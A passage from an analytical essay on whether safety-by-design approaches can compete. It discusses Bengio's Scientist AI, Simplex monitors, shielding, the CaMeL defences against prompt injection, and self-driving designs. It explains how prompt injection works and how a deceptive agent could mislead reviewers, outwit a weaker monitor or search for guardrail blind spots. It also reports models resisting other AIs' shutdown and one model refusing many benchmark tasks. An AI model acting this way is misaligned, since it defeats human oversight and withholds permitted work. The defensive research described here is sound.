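Tolmach and Klaus also recommend running the model and the real program on the same generated inputs and comparing the results. They further recommend deriving the model from the code with a fixed set of translation rules, rather than using a language model to translate it. If a rule is wrong, correcting it fixes every later translation.

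Publishing a proof's assumptions also helps. The Ethereum Foundation listed the assumptions behind one verified system, including a correct translation of the processor's official specification and the consistency of its memory. Buyers can use such a list to see how much "verified" covers.

Auditing takes human time, which does not shrink as computation gets cheaper. Suppose a component once needed 1,000 hours of work on proofs and 100 hours on its specification. If AI reduces the proofs to one hour of human work, the total falls from 1,100 hours to 101, and a better prover cannot bring it below 100. A rival who sells unverified software does neither job. The safety tax therefore falls steeply at first, then levels off at the time needed to decide what to prove. That may be acceptable for a firewall or a compression standard, where thousands of users share one specification, but it would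 be much harder to accept if every new product needed its own.

### People, biology and very large networks

Electrical frequency follows well-understood physics, but no comparable equation gives the effect of a new drug on a patient's liver or of a persuasive message on a voter. Ammann earlier answered critics that a model need not describe everything, as long as its limits are correct. ARIA's theory teams work on this kind of model, which allows for everything that could happen and usually for some things that couldn't.

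Limits that cover the real uncertainty can be too wide to use. Suppose a drug acts through ten successive reactions, and biologists know the strength of each only to within a factor of two in either direction. Each reaction then contributes a fourfold range, so the highest and lowest possible effects differ by a factor of 4^10, or about a million. A verifier using that model would reject every dose that might do any good. Biologists could narrow the limits by experiment, but faster proof search would do little to shorten the laboratory work.

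Ammann partly concedes the point. For epidemics, the climate and the wider economy, she suggests making scientific models easier to audit and checking them for consistency rather than correctness. The second premise is that safety structure holds a system back as built-in knowledge does. On this evidence, it is weak for software and electrical controls, where people can state the truth exactly, but much stronger for medicine and politics, where a formal model would either leave out what matters or forbid too much.

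Large neural networks present a different obstacle, because nobody can state mathematically what it would mean for a frontier model never to deceive anyone, let alone prove that it never will. Guaranteed safe AI avoids this problem by leaving the large network unverified and checking only what it produces. For example, people can rely on Claude's proofs about compression software without understanding Claude itself.

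Verification works well if the AI's output is a program or a setting on a machine. It does not work for an assistant that advises a minister or negotiates a contract, because the consequences depend on what people do after reading its words, and a verifier would need a model of those people. Much of the demand for AI is for this kind of help. If a gatekeeper can't approve such work, customers will go to a system without one unless the law prevents them.

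Asking an untrusted AI system to write the world model is also somewhat circular. Ammann says the programme assumes that AI agents can do much of this work without people trusting them blindly, but that how much they can do still depends on how aligned and reliable they are. She lists as an open question whether frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030. A system trying to mislead its reviewers would do better to leave something out of the world model, where only a person or another AI system might notice, than to tamper with a proof, where the checker would catch it.

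## Scientist AI: changing the training objective

Yoshua Bengio thinks it is essentially impossible to write a formula for harm wherever people and society are involved. His proposal, Scientist AI, would instead estimate the probability of harm from data, using descriptions in ordinary language. It would keep the large neural network, training by gradient descent and most of the usual text, but change the text's format and the training objective. Because the design builds in almost no knowledge of the world, it is the most direct attempt at an exception to the second premise, that safety structure holds a system back as built-in knowledge does.

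Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, in June 2025 to build the system. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) give the main statement of the theory in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They want to prevent "implicit agency", meaning goals that a system acquires without anyone specifying them. In their view, pretraining teaches a model to imitate people, including their drives, and reinforcement learning then rewards it for whatever wins approval. Bengio gave 80,000 Hours the example of models that disobey instructions to protect other AI systems from shutdown. Reward doesn't easily explain that behaviour, but imitation might, because people protect others like themselves.

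### From what people say to what is true

Before training, software would put each piece of data into one of two forms. The first, a communication act, records that someone said something, along with the source and date. If the Flat Earth Society says that the Earth is accelerating upwards, the record that it said so is true even if the claim is false. The second, the factual form, is for direct measurements, the outputs of programs and proven theorems. Engineers would choose the form for a whole source at a time, so they could mark a database of checked proofs as factual without reviewing every entry.

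Most text would be represented as communication acts. The verified facts are there mainly to teach the network what a factual statement looks like, so that people can later use the same form to ask about history or politics, where the data contain almost no verified facts.

The trained network, called the Predictor, takes a statement and some context and gives the probability that the statement is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* says these probabilities should be well calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the statements given a probability of 70% turn out to be true. The training target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that results from starting with broad assumptions and weighing all the evidence in the data.

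Suppose one in ten of a company's new drugs works, and the company announces success for 90% of the drugs that work and 60% of those that don't. A model that imitates the company will learn to announce success for 63% of the company's drugs, but a drug announced as a success has only a 14% chance of working (0.09 divided by 0.63). If an independent trial then reports an effect, as such trials do for 80% of working drugs and 5% of useless ones, the probability rises to 73%.

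A second learned component, the Explainer, generates unobserved statements that might account for a record, such as "the drug works" or "the company exaggerates". The Predictor estimates how likely each one is, and the system can average its answer over several sets of explanations. Whenever a record reports a claim, one of the statements the Explainer generates has to be that the claim is true. The Predictor therefore has to assign a probability to claims nobody has verified.

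Bengio expects facts about the world to be better explanations than facts about what people say, because a single fact about the world can account for remarks by many people. He also expects the factual form to carry over from mathematics and programs to psychology. If it doesn't, he says, the system will give uncertain answers. That failure would be fairly safe, but the network might instead misunderstand a question and answer it confidently. Bengio and colleagues assume that the network understands questions correctly, and they treat this as an assumption that experiments have to test.

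### No reward for consequences

The Predictor's training must depend only on how well it explains a fixed set of past data. Developers may not reward it, or choose one saved version over another, because of what happened after people acted on its answers. Bengio and colleagues call this consequence invariance. Without this rule, a system rewarded for accurate forecasts could earn more reward by making the world easier to predict. A climate model, by contrast, gives the same forecast whether or not people respond to it foolishly.

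The Predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers. Suppose it has to give the probability that a bank will fail. If it publishes 5%, depositors stay calm and the probability is 5%. If it publishes 90%, they withdraw their money and the probability is 90%. Either forecast would be accurate, so accuracy can't settle which to publish. The network estimates what would follow from each, and the ordinary program code around it, called the scaffold, chooses by a written rule that people can audit, such as publishing the less harmful forecast.

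The same network also acts as a guardrail. Before releasing an answer, the scaffold uses the network to estimate how much the answer would increase the chance of a specified harm, compared with giving no answer. If the increase reaches a threshold set by people, the scaffold withholds the answer.

Consequence invariance restricts how the system learns, and the guardrail restricts what it may do. Neither builds in knowledge about fields such as medicine or banking, so they could hold the system back only through these restrictions.

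### What the theorem proves

The paper's main theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that would raise the odds of the specified harm beyond a set limit even with the guardrail in place. Bengio and colleagues group all possible Predictors by their training error. Let R be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group when the networks have random starting weights, and let M be the most that training can multiply this share. Then, at every step of training,

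probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ M × R

If R is one in a trillion and M is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a billion. The proof takes only a few lines, because a limit that holds in every group also holds for the average across groups. Showing that M and R are small is harder, and the paper gives informal arguments for it.

R should be small because a serious harm usually requires many errors that fit together. In the paper's example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 turns of conversation with each of 100 users. If each error had a 1% chance and the errors were independent, the chance of making all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. Bengio and colleagues call this figure illustrative, and their theorem does not assume independence.

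Errors in a neural network often have a common cause, so assuming they are independent is unreliable here. A Predictor that wrongly learned that flattery is harmless might misjudge most of the 10,000 turns for that one reason. If one network in 1,000 learned this, R would be about 10^−3. The paper counts this kind of systematic misunderstanding as dangerous, so the theorem covers it, but only if such misunderstandings are rare.

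The argument about M is that no training signal points towards dangerous Predictors, so training could favour them only by accident. This is a good reason to expect less deliberate deception than from a system rewarded for results. It is a weaker reason to rule out accidental correlations between danger and the properties that training does favour.

Nobody can calculate either number directly for a real system. R is especially hard to estimate for well-trained Predictors, because random starting weights would almost never produce a network that accurate. Bengio and colleagues suggest searching for dangerous Predictors among those with similar training error. Such a search could refute the claim that R is small by finding many of them, but it could not prove the claim. In the interview, Bengio put the safety he is proposing at "99.999% basically", a figure that does not come from the theorem.

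The safety argument has several other conditions:

- A perfect Predictor must itself be safe over a long period of use, because small risks can accumulate. If each of 500 answers multiplies the odds of harm by 1.01, together they multiply them by about 145.
- Nobody may have chosen the training data in order to steer the system towards harm.
- The data must be in the two forms described above. The paper lists requirements for the software that would do this but gives no finished method.
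- People must specify which harm to avoid. The description need not be perfect, but Bengio and colleagues call choosing it a very difficult question of values.

The guarantee also depends on the evidence. If nothing in the data indicates that a chemical is poisonous, even a perfect Predictor may approve it.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) acknowledges that it does not cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or agents built on top of the Predictor. It also excludes hostile prompts and groups of Predictors that interact. The exclusion of agents matters most for competitiveness, since much of the commercial demand is for them. LawZero says there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety, meaning that the same training makes the Predictor both accurate and honest. Such a Predictor could still cost more or do less than a commercial agent.

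### Bengio's case that it can compete

Bengio doesn't expect the new training to cost much more than the old. It works with any network architecture, so LawZero could adopt other laboratories' improvements in areas such as memory. This is a good answer to the common fear that safe designs won't benefit from progress elsewhere.

He also expects the system to be more capable, because a model that learns causes should cope better when circumstances change. Suppose doctors give a drug only to their sickest patients, so those who take it die more often. If doctors began giving the drug to everyone, a model that had learned only the correlation would predict more deaths, while one that had learned why those patients were dying would not. Ordinary language models may also learn many causes in order to predict text, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

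Bengio and colleagues argue that a model trained on the new format can still learn everything an ordinary language model could. A good enough Predictor could give the probability of each possible next word in a document, which is what a language model does. They think the same architecture, data and computation would be enough, but they have not tested this. Training may need more computation than it does for an ordinary language model, because it also involves proposing and scoring explanations.

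The ban on rewarding results could be a larger handicap. Bengio once showed a room of reinforcement learning researchers a slide that read only "Reinforcement learning is evil." Scientist AI could study records of what other agents did and what happened next, but the Predictor could not learn by acting and being rewarded for the outcome. Silver and Sutton expect AI to improve by learning from its own experience in this way. If they are right, the second half of the second premise applies, because the design restricts a general method that can use more computation.

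LawZero plans to train models with fewer than ten billion weights from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size, trained on the same data. It also plans to fine-tune larger existing models and measure whether they deceive less without losing ability. This second test has already run into difficulty because open models' benchmark scores usually fell when the team fine-tuned them on anything. Bengio suspects that developers had trained the models too closely to the benchmarks.

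Fine-tuning is much cheaper than training from scratch, but it loses the mathematical guarantee. The theorem assumes that training starts from random weights, and an existing language model may already have picked up goals from human text. Bengio thinks a fine-tuned version would probably be safe anyway, and hopes good results would persuade others to pay for full training. LawZero would have to repeat the comparison at several sizes to learn whether any gap in ability grows with computation.

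### A guardrail first, an agent later

The first product would be a guardrail for other companies' agents. Bengio distrusts the usual arrangement, in which one language model monitors another, because the monitor might also be deceptive. A Scientist AI guardrail as capable as the agent would roughly double computing costs. Bengio says a guardrail could be smaller because it specialises in predicting harm, but he also warns that an agent may outwit a less intelligent monitor. A company that runs a full-sized monitor, though, already pays most of the cost of a full-sized guardrail. A guardrail also doesn't change how the agent is trained, so a company could adopt one without switching its agent to a new kind of model.

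Bengio now also wants to turn the Predictor into an agent. A scaffold would use the Predictor to estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve the user's goal and to cause harm. If one action has a 90% chance of success and a 3% chance of harm, and another has an 80% chance of success and a 0.1% chance of harm, a harm limit of 1% would allow only the second.

A powerful agent might search for actions that the guardrail wrongly classifies as safe. If the guardrail makes this mistake for one action in a million, an agent that searches ten million will find about ten. Bengio proposes training one network both to choose actions and to estimate their harm, and stopping it from optimising its actions where its harm estimates are unreliable. He says the same kind of mathematics can provide guarantees for this agent, but the 2026 paper leaves the agent's design to future work. He has also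 said that this work might take years rather than months.

Money is less of an obstacle than it was. In the April 2026 interview, Bengio said LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropy and that training a full-scale model from scratch would take billions. In July, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip maker NVIDIA was donating computing resources. By September, the governments of Canada and Germany had provided C$300 million, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). That should pay for a serious test, but not for a frontier model.

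*The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) reported that LawZero had about 40 staff in July and hoped to reach 100 within a year. A LawZero executive imagined working with companies such as Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, to add LawZero's methods to their models. In November, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* described Scientist AI as still under construction.

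The experimental work on LawZero's *Research* page concerns ordinary language models. In one study, models with 8 to 32 billion weights could easily identify which sentence they had been processing when researchers disturbed their internal activity. Developers sometimes use similar disturbances in training, so a model might be able to tell training from ordinary use. This supports Bengio's view that good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of safety, but it doesn't show that Scientist AI would work.

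### Attention, delay and unsafe rivals

Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio, doubted that Scientist AI would be more capable, because if it were, AI companies would be investing in it. Bengio replied that the companies did not really understand the idea, partly because he had not yet published the mathematics. He also said that competition keeps their attention on small improvements to the current method. They could afford to try a different one, he said, but it would take staff, new code and above all "mental focus".

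This is a plausible account of how a good idea might go unused. A company that moved a fifth of its researchers to Scientist AI could fall behind if the project failed. But the account also supports the case against safety by design, since a design that companies are too busy to consider will lose even if it is better. Now that the mathematics is public, convincing experiments would show how much of the problem was companies' lack of attention. Wiblin suggested that a company losing the current race might have more reason to take the risk. Bengio found this plausible but would prefer a coalition of governments to fund the most advanced systems.

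Bengio responds to critics who expect the system to arrive too late by proposing to release rough versions early, even if they don't meet the theorem's conditions, and strengthen the guarantees if there is time. He argues that even a 1% chance of catastrophe justifies the attempt. That is a good reason to fund the research, but it does not make the research faster. A guardrail could be useful years before a full agent is, so the fourth premise, about timing, is a much bigger problem for the agent than for the guardrail.

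Even if Scientist AI succeeded, unsafe systems would still exist. A reader of Wiblin's summary imagined two armies, one with an AI that advises soldiers where to aim and the other with an AI that fires the gun itself. The second army seems likely to win, however accurate the advice. An agentic Scientist AI might remove the first army's disadvantage, but it would need time to check each action for harm, and a reckless rival could skip those checks and act faster.

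Another reader hoped people could ask an honest AI whether a plan for building superintelligence would end in disaster. If it put the risk at 88.5%, they would know to stop. Someone replied that only a few people would ask and then heed the answer, while many would ask how to build superintelligence and others would go ahead with the risky plan to get there first.

Bengio largely agrees that a safe design is not enough, since anyone could remove the guardrail. He wants countries to sign treaties that require advanced AI to be safe, and expects governments to find this easier once a safe system can compete. To help with this, Scientist AI would only have to be good enough that governments no longer thought requiring safety meant giving up the benefits of AI.

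## Fixed rules around a learned system

Bengio's proposed guardrail is itself a neural network, so it protects people only as well as it has learned to recognise harm. Control engineers have long used a simpler guard, a small program that they can check completely, to constrain a program too complicated to check that way. The complicated program can be a neural network, and engineers can later replace it with a better one without changing the guard.

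### A simple controller behind a clever one

The computer scientist Lui Sha described the idea in a 2001 paper, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". His design, the Simplex architecture, combines two algorithms so that a system has the safety of one and the features of the other (Crenshaw 2008).

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) gives the example of sorting a list. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow program, bubble sort, is correct, but can't prove the same of a much faster one. They let the fast program rearrange the items, but not add, change or delete any, and then check that the result is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program takes too long, they use bubble sort instead. For a million items, the check takes about a million comparisons, while bubble sort can take 500 billion. The output is always correct, whatever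 program or person does the fast sorting.

A controller's commands are harder to check, because there may be no way to tell whether a command is correct. Sha's monitor therefore checks only whether the simple controller could still recover the system after the command. It rejects any command that might prevent this recovery and lets the rest through.

Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, whose normal flight controller is sophisticated and hard to verify. Its secondary controller uses control laws from the 747, which engineers had understood for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

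### A speed and a stopping distance

Suppose a learned program is driving a car towards a cliff, and the brakes can reduce the car's speed by at least 5 metres per second (m/s) every second. From a speed of v m/s, the car can then stop within v²/10 metres. Once a second, a monitor checks the program's next command by adding the distance the car would travel in that second to the distance it would then need to stop. If the total is less than the distance to the edge, the monitor allows the command.

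| Distance to edge | Speed | Proposed command | Covered in one second | Needed to stop afterwards | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 m | 20 m/s | speed up by 2 m/s | 21 m | 48.4 m | 69.4 m | allow |
| 59 m | 22 m/s | keep the same speed | 22 m | 48.4 m | 70.4 m | reject |
| 59 m | 22 m/s | slow down by 3 m/s | 20.5 m | 36.1 m | 56.6 m | allow |

When the monitor rejects the second command, the car could still stop with more than ten metres to spare, but a second later it could not stop in time. The monitor allows only commands that leave enough room to stop, so full braking is always available as a backup.

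The rule contains one fact about the world, the strength of the brakes, and no advice about where to go or how to drive smoothly. If a wet road halves the brakes' effect, the car needs 96.8 metres to stop from 22 m/s, and the monitor's calculations are wrong. Engineers can assume the weaker braking at all times, but then the car will be needlessly slow on dry roads.

### Shields for systems that learn

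*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applied a similar idea to reinforcement learning. The shield can act before the learner chooses, by giving it a list of safe actions, or afterwards, by replacing an unsafe choice. In the second case, the learner can also rank several actions, and the shield takes the highest-ranked safe one. A driving program that ranked keeping its speed first and gentle braking second would get the outcome in the third row of the table instead of an emergency stop.

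One of their examples is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. One to two litres a second flow in while the valve is open, and up to one litre a second can flow out at any time. The valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because the level has to stay below 100 and three seconds of inflow could add six litres. The designers don't know how the heater's energy use depends on the water level, so they leave that to the learner.

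To calculate a shield, a program treats the environment as an opponent in a game that always makes the worst move the designers' model permits. An action is safe if the controller can avoid breaking the rule from then on. For the tank, this game has 602 states. Alshiekh and colleagues proved that their shield forbids an action only if, according to the model, it could lead to a violation. The calculation depends on the rule and a rough model of the environment, so a learner with a trillion weights doesn't need a bigger shield than a small learner does.

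If the shield always corrects unsafe actions, the learner may never learn to avoid them, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

### Permissions for language-model agents

An AI agent that reads its user's email is vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a message or web page. Language models receive the user's request and the email as one stream of text, and no known method reliably makes them follow instructions in the request and ignore those in the email. In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues presented CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design that addresses prompt injection outside the model. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) explains the design with the example of a user who asks an agent to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about a meeting.

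1. A language model that sees only the user's request writes a short program, which fetches the email, extracts an address and sends the reminder to it.
2. An ordinary piece of software, the interpreter, runs the program. It fetches the email and tags it as untrusted.
3. A second language model, which has no access to tools, reads the email and returns an address. The interpreter tags the address as untrusted too, because it came from the email.
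4. Before sending anything, the interpreter applies a rule that allows email only to trusted recipients. If the user's settings list the address as trusted, the reminder goes out. Otherwise the interpreter can ask the user.

The planning model never reads the email, so nothing in the email can add a step to the program. The tags and the rule are there because the second model might still return the wrong address. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) says that the tags record where a piece of data came from and who may read it, and that each rule is a short function in ordinary code that returns "allow" or "deny".

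Willison had proposed the split between two models in 2023, without the tags. He prefers this kind of defence to a model trained to spot hostile text. He argues that a detector that catches 99% of attacks is a failure in security, because attackers will look for the other 1%.

### What the protection costs

AgentDojo is a set of 97 tasks involving email, banking, travel and workplace messages, with optional attacks. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, found that an unprotected agent based on GPT-4o completed 83.0% of the tasks when not under attack. They quote CaMeL's published result of 53.6%. Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL used 2.82 times the input tokens and 2.73 times the output tokens. Together, these figures suggest that CaMeL uses a little over four times as many tokens per completed task as the unprotected agent.

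CaMeL's loss in performance disappears where attacks are common. In tests with attacks, the unprotected agent completed 50.0% of its tasks and CaMeL completed 54.5%. The attacks succeeded in 57.7% of tests on the unprotected agent and in none on CaMeL.

Other measurements differ a good deal. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that an adapted version of CaMeL solved only 29 of the 97 harmless tasks, while two other permission systems, SecureClaw itself and Progent, solved 59 each. SecureClaw lets the agent see each result before choosing its next step, which probably explains much of the difference. CaMeL had the best security of the three, with no successful attacks in 629 cases.

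*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the loss shrinks as models improve, using tasks in which one agent delegates work to others. AssetOpsBench covers the maintenance of industrial equipment, and MultiAgentDojo divides AgentDojo's tools among several agents. The figures are percentages of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Model | AssetOpsBench, unprotected | AssetOpsBench, CaMeL | MultiAgentDojo, unprotected | MultiAgentDojo, CaMeL |
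|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 64.3 | 20.5 | 27.8 | 13.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9 | 55.4 | 76.3 | 42.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2 | 64.3 | 78.4 | 38.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5 | 82.1 | 86.6 | 73.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4 | 67.0 | 91.1 | 84.4 |

On AssetOpsBench, GPT-4.1 lost about a fifth of the tasks it could otherwise do when it ran under CaMeL, and GPT-5.5 lost about 6%, but Fable 5, the strongest model without protection, lost more than GPT-4.1. Fable 5's MultiAgentDojo figures also leave out the 52 tasks it refused to attempt. The margins of error are mostly between six and ten points, so the evidence that stronger models lose less under CaMeL is encouraging but thin. Peters-Gill and colleagues also built a version that keeps instructions and untrusted data apart when one agent passes work to another. It stopped every attack in their tests and lowered AssetOpsBench scores by a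 further 3.2 points on average.

CaMeL's permission rules were switched off, so all of these losses come from making the planner work without seeing the data. In most of the failures, an agent needed an extra step that became apparent only after it saw a result, and the program had no branch for that step. In others, one agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates, and the program continued as if the dates were correct.

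Turning the rules on could add to the loss. As Willison explains, the interpreter may then refuse an action or wait for the user to approve it.

Planning in advance is harder still for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write a program with branches for whatever might appear, such as a cookie banner. These programs averaged 213 lines, against 52 for AgentDojo tasks, and any one run used only about half of the steps. In a comparison with an unprotected Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent on 109 tasks, the protected version succeeded 28% of the time on the first attempt and 57% within five attempts. The 57% figure assumes there is a way to identify the successful attempt. The design used 1.88 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent.

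For agents that work in a web browser, *SPIDES* (2026) estimates a cost of $0.37 to $1.42 per task with its protection and $0.17 to $0.66 without. The protection roughly doubles the cost, a far higher tax than Leike expected most buyers to accept. But a company that handles confidential data may be unwilling to run an unprotected agent, and would then compare the cost of the protected agent with that of an employee.

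### Why a better learner doesn't replace the rule

Hand-written chess knowledge lost because the programs that replaced it did the same job of choosing moves. The stopping-distance rule does a different job from the driving program. It ensures that the car can stop in time, whoever or whatever is driving, so a better driver doesn't replace it. One of Sha's examples of a part that nobody can verify is a hospital patient who controls a painkiller pump by pressing a button. The pump has to be safe whatever the patient does, so it would still need its limit if the patient were cleverer.

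A better learner can also reduce the performance lost to a rule. For example, a driver who sees the cliff early slows down in time and seldom triggers the monitor. Similarly, Foerster and colleagues expect better planners to improve their results without any change to the architecture. In their tests, the choice of planner made a large difference, whereas the success rate within five attempts stayed between 65% and 68% when they changed the model that interprets the screen.

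CaMeLoT gives planners another way to use a rule, by checking the whole program against it before any of the program runs. For example, a company's security team might require an agent to get approval before it disconnects a computer from the network. If some path through the program skips the approval, the checker returns that path to the planner, which can repair the program. A more capable planner should need to make fewer repairs.

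The second premise claims that safety structure is the kind of built-in knowledge that loses, and that it limits learning. The first claim therefore fails for rules like these, but the second is harder to dismiss. A 777's normal controller has to keep the plane within the region where the old 747 control laws could take over. If a learned controller could fly safely well outside that region, each improvement to it would increase the performance lost to the restriction. Sha points out that engineers can replace the simple backup with a better one once they have verified the replacement, and proofs that take less work should make that easier. The safe region can then grow, but only as fast as people verify new backups.

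CaMeL's permission rules only limit what an agent may do, but its separation of planning from data also dictates how the agent works. That separation looks more like the structure Sutton warns against, since an agent that learns to adjust its plans as it goes will usually need to see its results. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, introduces a paper that openly accepts this limitation and proposes designs that deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks. SecureClaw's better results suggest that permission rules may last longer than rules that stop an agent from seeing its results.

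Learning could also remove the need for a rule. In the MultiAgentDojo tests, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL. Bhagwatkar and colleagues got the same perfect score on AgentDojo by having a language model clean up each result before the agent read it. Their agent completed 74% of its harmless tasks, compared with 53.6% for CaMeL. If these scores reflected real security, the learned defences would have won as learned chess programs did.

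A perfect score on a benchmark's fixed list of attacks is probably little evidence that a learned defence will stop new ones. Bhagwatkar and colleagues think the attacks in such benchmarks are too weak, and Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large public competition in which every frontier model tested failed against some attacks. CaMeL's separation, by contrast, keeps instructions in an email from adding steps to the plan, however they are worded. This advantage matters most to buyers who need assurance, meaning evidence that a system is acceptably safe. A learned defence may be enough for an email assistant for private use.

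### What the rules have to know in advance

All of these designs require people to specify what is dangerous. This is easy when the danger is a cliff, and fairly easy for a bank, which can list the accounts an agent may pay. It is harder when the same action can have different effects. A click at one point on the screen might log in to an account or delete a file, depending on what is there, so Foerster and colleagues left permission rules out of their tests.

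People also have to write the rules and keep them up to date. *SPA* (2026) points out that the more detailed permission systems are only as reliable as the rule somebody wrote for each tool. Asking the user about doubtful cases helps up to a point, but Willison worries that people asked to approve too many actions will start saying yes to everything.

A rule can also block harmless work. Some systems label data as confidential and pass the label on to whatever an agent produces after reading it. An agent that has looked up a salary might then be unable to email a restaurant. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated how such labels spread among agents that share a task. Limiting the sensitive tools to a few agents slowed the spread. Using more agents also slowed it, but added connections to monitor. Five fully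 connected agents have 10 connections, and twenty have 190. No arrangement prevented the problem, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need a way to remove labels safely. Their simulation counted labelled actions and did not use language models, so the number of useful tasks lost in practice could be higher or lower.

CaMeLoT blocks some safe plans for a different reason. It assumes a loop in the program might run any number of times, so it can reject a plan because of something that would never happen.

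Rules also miss harms that nobody thought of. The stopping-distance monitor won't stop the car from hitting a cyclist who comes from the side, because its model contains only a cliff. CaMeL can make sure a summary goes to the right person, but not that the summary is accurate. As agents take on more kinds of work, more of the possible harm will probably fall outside the rules, even if every existing rule still holds.

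Finally, Sha's guarantee assumes that the complicated part cannot interfere with the monitor or the backup, and that the backup can act in time. A sorting program in its own compartment easily meets these conditions. They are harder to meet with an agent that can write and run code, as AISI's tests with weak sandboxes showed. The software that confines such an agent has to be as trustworthy as the rule, so verifying it is one of the better uses for the proofs that AI systems can now produce with little effort.

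## Self-driving cars as a market test

Self-driving car companies are trying to do the same job with different amounts of engineered structure. Tesla and the British company Wayve rely mainly on one large learned network. Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, adds extra sensors, detailed maps and a separate safety check to its learned models. Their results bear on the first premise, about which designs get overtaken, and on the third, about what developers and customers choose.

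### From four stages to one network

The classic design is a chain of perception, prediction, planning and control. Suppose a car comes up behind a cyclist who is approaching a parked van. Perception turns the sensor readings into a list of objects, including a bicycle 18 metres ahead moving at 4 m/s. Prediction estimates a 70% chance that the cyclist will swing out around the van. Planning chooses a path that keeps the car behind the bicycle, and control turns that path into brake pressure and a steering angle.

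If the car gets too close to the bicycle, engineers can search the record for the stage that failed and repair that stage alone. For example, perception may have wrongly put the bicycle at 25 metres. A pure end-to-end network may contain no number that an engineer could recognise as the distance to the bicycle, so engineers usually collect more examples of such scenes, retrain the network, and check that it has not become worse at something else.

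The advantage of a single network is that training can adjust every part of it to improve the final result. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, says in Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* that corrections flow from the controls back to the sensor inputs. He gives examples of judgments that are hard to write as code, such as whether to steer around a puddle or briefly enter an empty oncoming lane. Tesla's network learns to make these judgments from recordings of human drivers.

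### Tesla and Wayve

Tesla replaced its hand-written driving code in 2024. According to the release notes quoted in Electrek's *Tesla finally releases FSD v12, its last hope for self-driving*, one network trained on millions of video clips replaced more than 300,000 lines of code for city streets. Fortune (2025) reports that Tesla replaced the rest of the software at the end of September. Elluswamy has said that Tesla used to prefer explicit modules because they were much easier to debug, but found human values very hard to put into code.

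Wayve, which sells its driving system to carmakers such as Nissan, took the end-to-end approach from its start in 2017. In Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, gives a commercial reason for the design. He says that building a separate network for each customer's needs would overload the company, so it spreads its costs over one network that can adapt quickly.

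Both companies expect simple designs to win because of the bitter lesson, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. But the article also notes that Wayve's own diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system", and that Wayve has described an emergency reflex that can use additional sensors. A reader added that George Hotz's company, comma, uses a separate safety processor to check data passing between its software and the car. Hotz doesn't want a driving program to contain code about traffic cones, but his company apparently still wants a check outside the learned system.

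### Waymo's mixture

Waymo's early software had many specialised models, such as one for detecting pedestrians and another for traffic lights. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls this arrangement "modular spaghetti" that becomes unmaintainable at scale. The company now prefers a few large models, which let the data determine what is relevant instead of "brittle human priors". Much of this reasoning closely resembles Sutton's.

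Waymo has also tried a purer end-to-end design. *EMMA* (2024) describes a research model, built on Google's Gemini, that maps camera data directly to planned paths. The model matched or beat models trained for individual tasks, but it was poor at spatial reasoning and needed a lot of computation, so Waymo did not consider it ready for the road. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, told Understanding AI that such designs are easy to start with but "wildly inadequate" for full autonomy at scale.

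Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes three large learned parts of the commercial system. The first reacts quickly, combining data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers. The second is a slower model, trained using Gemini, that interprets unusual scenes. For example, it can prompt the car to take another route if a vehicle is on fire beside an open lane. The third uses the output of the other two to predict what other road users will do and to propose a path.

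Engineers train these parts together, so corrections pass through all of them, as in Tesla's network. The parts exchange learned representations as well as a readable list of objects and road features. The usual objection to modules is that each one optimises its own target and passes on only a summary, and much of that objection does not apply here. Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo says that "end-to-end" describes a way of training, and that a system trained this way can still have modules. By the stricter definition, which allows no hand-designed stages, Waymo's system is a hybrid.

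A separate validation layer then checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws, and can block it. This layer does the same kind of job as the monitor in Sha's Simplex architecture. But Waymo says it is based on AI, so engineers probably can't verify it as completely as they could a short program with one stopping rule.

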